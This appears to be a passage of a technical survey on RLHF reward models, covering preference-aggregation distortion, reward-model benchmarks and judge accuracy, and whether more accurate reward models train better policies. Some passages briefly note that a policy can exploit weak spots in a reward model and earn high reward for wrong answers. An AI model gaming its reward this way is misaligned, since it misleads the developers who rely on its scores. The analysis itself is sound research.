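Gölz and colleagues ask whether preference training at least serves users well on average. They define *distortion* as the highest average benefit any allowed policy could provide, divided by the average benefit of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy always achieves the highest possible average benefit, while 2 means users may get only half of it on average. Each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number $k$ multiplies the difference in benefit. A larger $k$ means that users more reliably choose the answer that is better for them.

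Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $k = 5$ and 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses A. About 38% of the majority also choose A, because the difference in benefit is so small for them. A therefore wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons and looks no better than the other answers, although its average benefit is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. With many such alternatives, a method that uses one comparison per user has little chance of finding A. In general, no such method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $k/2$.

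Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF falls short of the best possible guarantee, a distortion of about $k/2$. Its worst-case distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and can grow exponentially in $k$ if training includes a KL limit. The bad cases arise when people mostly compare answers against one that the reference policy almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of accuracy on the answers that the policy has to choose between. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best guarantee. It trains a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy, without reducing preferences to a single score.

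*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes the exponential result look less alarming. It analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the compared answers and those the reference policy produces. When the two match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. InstructGPT came fairly close to a match, because most of its comparisons were between answers from supervised models like its reference policy. A developer who trains on an old public dataset of other models' answers may have a much larger mismatch.

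Nash learning can also ignore minority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, unpenalised Nash learning produces a policy that always gives that answer. Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average over all users, so some users can still get poor results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) explores whether the same guarantee could hold for many overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ policies, each with only a fraction of the data.

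### Scores that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The distribution is wide where annotators seem to apply different standards. On Anthropic's mixed data, their best version scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, but lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of the distribution, which penalised answers that some annotators would strongly reject. When they ranked by the average instead, the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of jailbreaks, worse than the ordinary model.

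Comparisons alone don't fix the width of these ranges. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They add two coarse labels for individual answers, recording whether each clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one must have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with many split votes. However, they generated the coarse labels with other reward models or AI judges, so part of the reward no longer comes directly from people.

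A personalised reward model treats disagreement as information about the user. It takes in details such as the user's group or earlier choices, and scores answers for that user. Fang and colleagues note that other methods learn a separate reward for each group. These methods need data about users, and someone still has to decide which groups to recognise.

Users can also state their preferences in the prompt, in which case an ordinary reward model could in principle adapt to them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on this ability. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in features such as formality, detail and technicality, and then four prompts that each made a different answer the best fit. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation suited to a community workshop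 for teenagers.

A reward model that ignored the stated preference would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time. The best models in the test reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the best answer, so they used the stated preference but still chose the wrong answer about half the time. The preferences were unusually easy to detect because each prompt spelled one out. They were also synthetic and mostly about style, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand. Their results don't show how well reward models would handle differences in values, or preferences that users leave unsaid.

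### The case for a single score

For many everyday requests, these problems hardly arise. If nearly everyone prefers working code to broken code, Borda count, majority rule and average benefit all favour the working code. Disagreement often comes from random error, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score still ranks answers by average benefit if that error is similar for every answer. They also see some merit in a rule that gives little weight to extreme preferences, because a policy that catered to the people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average benefit as a target, because a developer who wants the greatest total benefit across users needs to know only the average benefit of each answer.

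A poor default is also easy to correct when the user notices it. Someone who wanted tea can ask again, and someone who finds an answer too long can ask for a shorter one. This defence is much weaker for the low-income student in the grant example, who can't ask about a grant the chatbot never mentioned.

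## How accurate are reward models on hard tasks?

A reward model's scores help only if they rank better answers above worse ones. Researchers measure this accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of comparisons, each with a labelled winner. Accuracy varies greatly with the comparisons chosen. One well-known reward model gets 94% on an older benchmark and 71% on a harder one.

The tests cover two main kinds of judge. A *scalar reward model*, the kind described so far, outputs one number per answer. A *generative judge* is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. The strongest generative judges reason before they give a verdict.

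### What the main benchmarks test

RewardBench (Lambert and others, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has nearly 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with two answers. The worse answer often has a visible defect, such as a bug in a short program. One prompt asks for one more line of a poem. The answer labelled better adds one line, and the other adds six. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this item on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and on JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. GPT-6 Astra gave the one-line answer an 86% probability of being better, while JEV gave the six-line answer 97%.

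RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer a wrong answer to a right one when the wrong one is more detailed or better formatted. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. For example, if a prompt asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, an easy pair might compare a full explanation of the right answer, 100, with a single sentence giving the wrong answer, 110. A hard pair would compare a single sentence giving 100 with a formatted derivation that ends in 110. The mistake is the same in both pairs, so a drop in accuracy between them comes mainly from style.

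JudgeBench uses questions with objectively correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One item asks how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. If drag grows with the square of speed, the distance is

$$h = -\frac{m}{2k}\ln(1 - 0.95^2)$$

With a mass $m$ of 80 and a drag coefficient $k$ of 0.27, this gives 345 metres. One answer ends with 345 after a flawed derivation, and the other ends with 270. The answer with the correct result is labelled as better. GPT-6 chose it with 94% probability, but JEV put 91% on the wrong one. A judge that doesn't do the calculation has little evidence of which result is correct, and it may mark down the correct answer for its flawed derivation.

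Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The other part tests correctness. A language model answers each prompt 32 times, and an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. For a programming task, the check runs unit tests, and the reward model must choose between a program that passed and one that failed. Both programs come from the same model, so they often look alike, and the mistakes occurred naturally.

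*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished and from real users. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% on those. A maths item gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The wrong answers call it obtuse, two of them after stating that 80° is more than 90°. Another item asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers explain the Greek root, but only one has all the emojis. A small set called Ties has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't score some right answers much higher than others.

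RewardBench 2 requires a reward model to pick the right answer from four, which is harder than picking from two. A model that rated the right answer above each wrong one 87% of the time would pick it from all four only 66% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. The comparisons aren't actually independent, because all three involve the same right answer, so accuracy usually drops less than this. Still, 66% on RewardBench 2 can reflect much better judgement than 66% on a benchmark of pairs.

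### Scores in 2024 and 2025

The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 picked the correct answer in 69% of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. It scored 79% on maths problems but 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 50%. Judges have since improved a great deal. On 400 pairs that Li and colleagues drew from the same collection in 2026, GPT-6 scored 88% overall and 91% on GPQA.

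Malik and colleagues found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. These were some of the leading results in 2025, as percentages:

| Judge | Overall | Maths | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (scalar) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
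| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version (scalar) | 78.4 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (generative) | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

The top model is a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Its lead over Gemini comes largely from safety, factuality and Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question asked. Gemini scored 12 points higher on maths. The overall score weights all six domains equally, so a developer who mainly wanted to train a maths model would have ranked these judges differently.

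Precise instructions were hard for both kinds of judge. Checking for a missing emoji takes no expertise, but the judge has to go through the answer sentence by sentence. Newer generative judges seem better at this. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a judge ranks answers by how closely they follow instructions. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than random. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 0.13, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.51.

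Reward models with high accuracy on labelled benchmarks are also much less accurate at predicting human votes. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models. Nine scored between 76% and 86% on RewardBench but matched only 59.5% to 63.5% of the votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Another five scored 87% to 89% on RewardBench and did no better on the votes. The researchers had deliberately trained the other three on reversed labels. The two scores have a correlation of 0.94 across all 17 models, but only about 0.2 when the worst two of those three are excluded. RewardBench can identify a broken reward model, but it is little help in finding which working model best predicts people's votes.

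That doesn't mean the reward models were wrong about nearly 40% of the pairs, since each label is one person's vote and voters disagree.

### Seventeen judges on the same items

The clearest recent comparison is by Li and colleagues, from September 2026. They gave 17 judges the same 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, then tested three of the judges on 500 prompts from RM-Bench. They used the weaker Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The table below gives accuracies as percentages, and its last three columns split the RM-Bench results by which answer was written more elaborately.

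| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 94.0 | 71.1 | 91.9 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 |

Most of these judges now get similar scores on RewardBench. Apart from PairRM, an older reward model that got 65.5%, all 17 scored between 87% and 95%. On JudgeBench the same judges ranged from 64% to 93%. Skywork was ahead of GPT-6 on RewardBench but 22 points behind it on JudgeBench.

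JEV's deficit against GPT-6 came from items of intermediate difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other language-model judges got them wrong. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13 points on items that three to five of those judges got wrong, and by 15 points on items that six to nine got wrong. Both scored nearly 100% on items that all 13 got right and 9.6% on items that at least ten got wrong, though many of the labels in that last group were questionable.

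Every judge that Li and colleagues tried did badly at judging whether an answer to a general question contained a false or made-up claim. The judges had no reference text or search tool. They were tested on 200 answers, each 20 to 400 words long. Half contained such a claim according to human labels, so guessing would get 50%. JEV got 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini 54% and GPT-5.4 56%, and their average stated confidence was above 90%. The same three judges got 69% to 70% when checking a summary against its source document.

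This result matters for RLHF because reward models routinely score long answers without a reference answer. But the researchers did not test GPT-6 as a judge, and they did not recheck these labels. The judges also had to assess a single answer, which may be harder than choosing the better of two.

### Reading a verdict off the text, and deriving it

Li and colleagues explain their results with a distinction between two kinds of verdict. A judge can read some verdicts off the text: whether an answer refuses a request, say, or whether it contradicts a document supplied with the question. Other verdicts must be derived, which means that the judge has to calculate something, trace a program or work through a puzzle. They grouped items from several benchmarks by skill and compared JEV with GPT-6:

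| Skill being judged | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Factual accuracy, with evidence supplied | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Maths | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

The two judges scored within about two points of each other on the first three skills, and JEV trailed by 7 to 28 points on the rest. The code results show that the gap depends more on the work required than on the subject. Both judges scored at least 99% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. On JudgeBench's code items, where the judge must work out what a program does, JEV trailed by 21 points.

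The researchers drew this distinction after seeing the results, so it could have fitted these benchmarks by luck. They then ran a test they had planned in advance, on 570 new pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. JEV got 76% and GPT-6 got 90%, much as the distinction would predict.

Wrong labels could also produce such a gap if GPT-6 made the same mistakes as the benchmarks. To check, Li and colleagues took a subset of 990 items and reviewed each one where either judge disagreed with the label. A team member judged these items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 then made a second pass, and one of the authors settled the cases where the two disagreed. On JudgeBench, the judges differed on 69 items. The reviewers agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11, so the gap there is real. On RewardBench, they agreed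 with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disputed items and with JEV on five, so the apparent tie there is partly due to imperfect labels.

The reviewers belonged to the research team. Because they checked disputed items rather than a random sample, their review is much better evidence about which judge was right in a dispute than about how many labels are wrong overall.

### Is the problem ability or style?

One explanation for the weaker judges' results is that a judge must be able to solve a problem to recognise a correct solution. Another is that reward models learn to favour surface style, such as length and formatting, because annotators often do. If ability is the problem, a weak judge should lag on maths even when the two answers look alike. If style is the problem, it should lag on ordinary chat too, whenever the worse answer is more elaborate.

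RM-Bench can distinguish between these predictions because it varies style and subject independently. The table shows how many percentage points JEV was ahead of (+) or behind (−) GPT-6.

| Subject | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +10.1 | +0.9 | −9.1 |
| Code | −10.9 | −17.4 | −21.8 |
| Maths | −8.7 | −16.2 | −23.4 |

Both explanations are partly right. On chat, JEV is as accurate as GPT-6 when the answers match in style, and which judge does better depends only on style. On maths and code, JEV is much less accurate than GPT-6 even when the styles match, and the gap widens when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

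Style accounts for most of the gap between Skywork and GPT-6 on RM-Bench. Skywork was 4.5 points behind when the right and wrong answers had matching styles, but 19.6 points behind when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy was less than two points lower in the second case than in the first.

The evidence suggests that limited ability explains the poor results on JudgeBench. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 19 points on pairs whose answers were nearly the same length. When the lengths differed, it picked the longer answer 46% of the time, so it didn't generally favor longer answers. Telling it to prioritize the correctness of the final answer raised its accuracy by less than a point. Li and colleagues ran these checks on JEV but not on Skywork. However, GPT-4.1, a general model that answers without reasoning first, got almost exactly the same JudgeBench score as Skywork, so poor performance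 there is evidently not limited to scalar reward models.

Malik and colleagues varied the starting model and the preference data separately when training scalar reward models. With one 8-billion-parameter starting model, changing the data raised the Focus score from 71% to 94% but barely changed the maths score, which went from 62% to 61%. Changing the starting model affected maths more. When trained on the same combined data, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 72% on maths, compared with 58% for the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model and 70% for one ten times larger built on Llama 3.1. Qwen models are strong at maths, and the reward model seems to inherit that skill. There were only 183 maths items, so differences of a few points could be chance, and the choice of data did change the Qwen model's maths score by 7 points. Still, preference data seems much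 better at teaching a reward model what to look for than at teaching it to do maths.

A judge limited by ability should do better when given the material needed to settle a question. Chen and colleagues tested this with Skill-RM, which gives a generative judge written procedures and tools to use as needed. Adding material specific to each item, such as reference answers or the output of a checking program, raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 82.1% to 89.7% but left its accuracy on RM-Bench at 91.5%. Giving the underlying judge a Python tool without those procedures slightly lowered its JudgeBench score, so having a tool doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it well.

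The evidence that *training* causes the style bias is weaker. RM-Bench shows that Skywork responds to style, but not what causes this. A direct test would be to train the same starting model twice, once on ordinary comparisons and once on comparisons in which elaborate answers win no more often than plain ones.

The bias is also avoidable in a scalar model. Chen and colleagues list an average of 92.8% on RM-Bench for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. To reach that average, the model would need at least 78% in the hardest condition, even with perfect scores in the two easier ones. The version that Li and colleagues tested scored 70.6% in the hardest condition. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward model either. In Chen and colleagues' list, two 32-billion-parameter reward models that reason before judging scored 56% and 76% on JudgeBench, while the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2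 scored 80%.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Those last comparisons need some caution, because Chen and colleagues combined scores copied from other papers with scores from their own runs. Even nominally identical tests can give different results. Chen and colleagues list 73.4% on JudgeBench for the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, while Li and colleagues measured 71.1%. For Qwen3.5-27B, a generative judge, the corresponding figures are 80.8% and 77.4%.

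The wording of a judge's instructions can affect its accuracy far more than that. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 as a judge with two existing sets of instructions, and it got 86% on pairs of maths answers with one set and 63% with the other. Malik and colleagues tried two methods for each generative judge, asking it either to choose the best of four answers or to rate each answer separately, and reported the better result. This is reasonable when nobody knows the best method, but it gives generative judges two attempts while a scalar model gets one.

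Researchers also change the benchmarks. Li and colleagues used only 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 and left out the Ties category. Skywork scored 79% and GPT-6 scored 75%, but with so few prompts, either could be the better judge. Because of these changes, Skywork's 79% also isn't comparable with the 78.4% that Malik and colleagues reported for the same model.

Faulty labels also limit what a high score can mean. In HaluEval, a set of answers with factuality labels, the judges JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 26 of the items that Li and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers decided that the judges were right on 24 of them. One answer, "the period of Great Depression", is labelled wrong because the reference answer is "1930s". Other labels reflect a policy choice. For a RewardBench 2 prompt asking how to build a homemade tattoo gun, the response labelled best refuses to help. Many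 people would prefer the instructions, but a reward model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

### The price of a better judge

Reasoning judges are much better on hard items, but cost and speed are among the reasons not to use them for everything. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments and typically took 1.9 seconds for each, while JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 and took 0.15 seconds for each. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes, so these differences add up quickly.

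A compromise is to use a cheap judge when its confidence is high and an expensive one otherwise. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, accepting JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and using GPT-6 for the rest. The combination was 93.4% accurate, slightly better than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It worked because the two judges make different mistakes and JEV's confidence was usually low when it was wrong.

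Skywork's scores were a much poorer guide to its mistakes. The researchers accepted its choice when the two answers' scores differed by at least 4 and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. Compared with using GPT-6 alone, this raised accuracy by 2.8 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 6.7 points on JudgeBench. Skywork decided 91 of the 270 JudgeBench pairs, and the combination got 18 fewer pairs right than GPT-6 did alone. Even if GPT-6 got all 91 of those pairs right, Skywork got only 73 right, so its accuracy on them was at most 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 means that about 98% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. The formula predicts which answer people choose, not which is correct, so people might have made the same mistakes. But a policy trained on these scores would still get a large reward for some wrong answers.

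## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. Training a policy with each candidate and comparing the results would be a more direct test, but it takes far more compute. Several research groups have done this on a small scale. They found that a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it chooses among finished answers, but a much weaker guide to how good a policy trained with it will be, at least once accuracy is above a fairly low level.

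### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested both uses on Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For best-of-N, they used the version trained with SFT only. It generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The prompts came from seven existing tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers it picked. Its score on the maths part of the benchmark predicted its results in maths and coding especially well. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

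Malik and colleagues then trained the SFT model by PPO with 17 reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, and the best PPO policy scored higher. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so the results would not show whether some policies got worse later in training.

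Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 8B but had different post-training. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, though the choice of starting model mattered more. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

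Best-of-N results still tracked benchmark scores with these mismatched reward models included. So the mismatched models could apparently choose well among the SFT model's answers yet fail as a reward for training it. The experiment doesn't establish why. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts rather than download the finished reward model.

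### What human voters thought

Frick and colleagues had people evaluate the trained models, whereas that experiment used automated tests. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, they built comparisons between its top-scoring answer and another picked at random, then trained a copy of Llama on those comparisons with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models over six days in September 2024.

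The two highest-rated policies were trained with reward models from the same family, Athene, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The lowest-rated policy was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama, although the differences were within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular and did well on the original RewardBench, but higher RewardBench scores among them were correlated with worse policies.

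Accuracy on a different set of comparisons predicted a policy's rating much better. Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, the best predictor was how often the reward model agreed with individual human votes. It was better than accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and better than measures of whether the reward model ranked whole chatbots in the right order. The researchers also scored each reward model separately on categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's rating better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

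Nine reward models are too few to settle this, because a correlation of 0.80 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95. The policy also had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, which scored only answers that Llama had written before DPO training. That makes the experiment closer to best-of-N than to PPO, which may be partly why accuracy predicted the trained models' performance so well.

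### Similar accuracy, different policies

To vary accuracy, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn supplied the gold reward, the standard that the others were meant to match. They then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each of the others and measured how much of the possible improvement in gold reward this achieved. A score of 100 per cent would mean that training on the imperfect reward model worked as well as training on the gold reward itself.

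Accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. It therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the PPO results, and reward models with nearly the same accuracy often produced quite different policies. The gold rewards were also reward models, most of them trained on partly reversed labels, so the experiment measures how errors carry over from one model to another, not what people would think of the policies.

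Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, a language model from 2019, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models were based on Longformer, another small model, and scored answers for relevance, factuality or completeness. To get a range of accuracies, the researchers saved each reward model at many points in its training. They report that the best policies came from reward models somewhere in the middle of that range.

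This is weak evidence for a paradox. The most accurate reward models in the study were only 69% to 77% accurate, depending on the task. Other reward models, rather than people, graded the policies' answers. Those graders were 70% to 78% accurate, so a policy could have scored well because of their mistakes. The listed settings also give a single random seed. If accuracy stops mattering beyond some level, as Malik and colleagues found, then chance decides which of the reward models above that level produces the best policy. Among ten such models, the most accurate would do so only a tenth of the time, and the best policy would usually come from a reward model that was neither the most nor the least accurate.

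Stopping a reward model's training early changes its accuracy and usually also how far apart its scores are. Chen and colleagues found that in two of their three tasks, the reward model used to train the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. They acknowledge testing only one dataset, one reward-model architecture and T5 policies. Their results fit the view that the last few points of accuracy may bring no benefit, but they don't show that a developer should avoid gaining those points.

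### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow to train a policy. Training depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

Consider a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer. Raising an answer's logit makes the answer more probable. The gradient is the direction in which training changes these numbers, and for an answer $y$ it is

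$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An answer becomes more probable if its reward is above average, and the push is proportional to how far above average it is.

Suppose the policy can write four answers, each with a probability of 25%. One reward model ranks all four correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Another swaps the second and third answers, so it ranks only five of the six pairs correctly, but its scores are far apart.

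| Answer | Narrow scores | Gradient | Wide scores | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.53 | +0.00375 | 1.0 | +0.15 |
| Second | 0.52 | +0.00125 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Third | 0.51 | −0.00125 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worst | 0.50 | −0.00375 | 0.0 | −0.10 |

One training step with a step size of 1 raises the best answer's probability to 25.1% with the narrow scores and 28.9% with the wide scores. If the four answers' true values are 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the wide scores improve the policy's average by nearly 30 times as much, despite the mistake. The KL penalty adds to the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by 1.35 with the narrow scores and by about 22,000 with the wide ones.

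With best-of-N, however, the narrow reward model would pick the best of the four answers every time, because any gap is enough to decide which score is highest. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

They measure the spread by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean. They prove that when the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range. A reward model can use most of that range on answers the policy almost never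 writes, such as gibberish, which leaves little to separate the answers the policy does write.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on several rewards. An existing reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained five new reward models to predict it, using different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between other models' answers. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps. All the rewards were put on a common scale. These are five of the seven:

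| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

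The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward and could reverse. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

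Accuracy alone correlated negatively with improvement, but this was largely due to the experiment's design. Two of the seven rewards were perfectly accurate and had the lowest variances, one of them deliberately. Among the five learned reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship between accuracy and improvement changes with the reward models tested. Their experiment does show that a correct ranking isn't enough for fast training.

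### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

Razin and colleagues saw the same trends as before when they multiplied rewards in preliminary experiments, although multiplying is the obvious way to spread the narrow scores as far apart as the wide ones. A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives every prompt rewards with the same spread. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

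This removes the problem in the four-answer example. The division scales the narrow scores up by a factor of 89 and the wide scores by 2.7. One step now raises the policy's average by 0.28 points with the narrow scores and 0.25 with the wide ones, so the more accurate reward model produces the larger gain.

But the example assumes that the narrow scores are exactly right. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The wide scores would still rank the best answer above the worst almost every time, but the narrow scores would do so only 66% of the time. When the ranking was wrong, GRPO would update the model just as strongly as when it was right. A small gap between a real reward model's scores often means that the two answers are about equally good or that the reward model can't reliably distinguish them, and GRPO discards that information when it divides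 by the standard deviation of the scores.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the minimum error in the estimated gradient for that prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this division with a Bradley-Terry reward model and found that removing it made answers better and more varied. With exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

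Even with exact rewards, division changes which prompts count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works this out for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, GRPO weights a small improvement in $p$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where the rewards vary less. Larger steps are useful when the spread is small because the reward is correct but nearly flat. However, the division also enlarges the steps when a small spread is mostly error.

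### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

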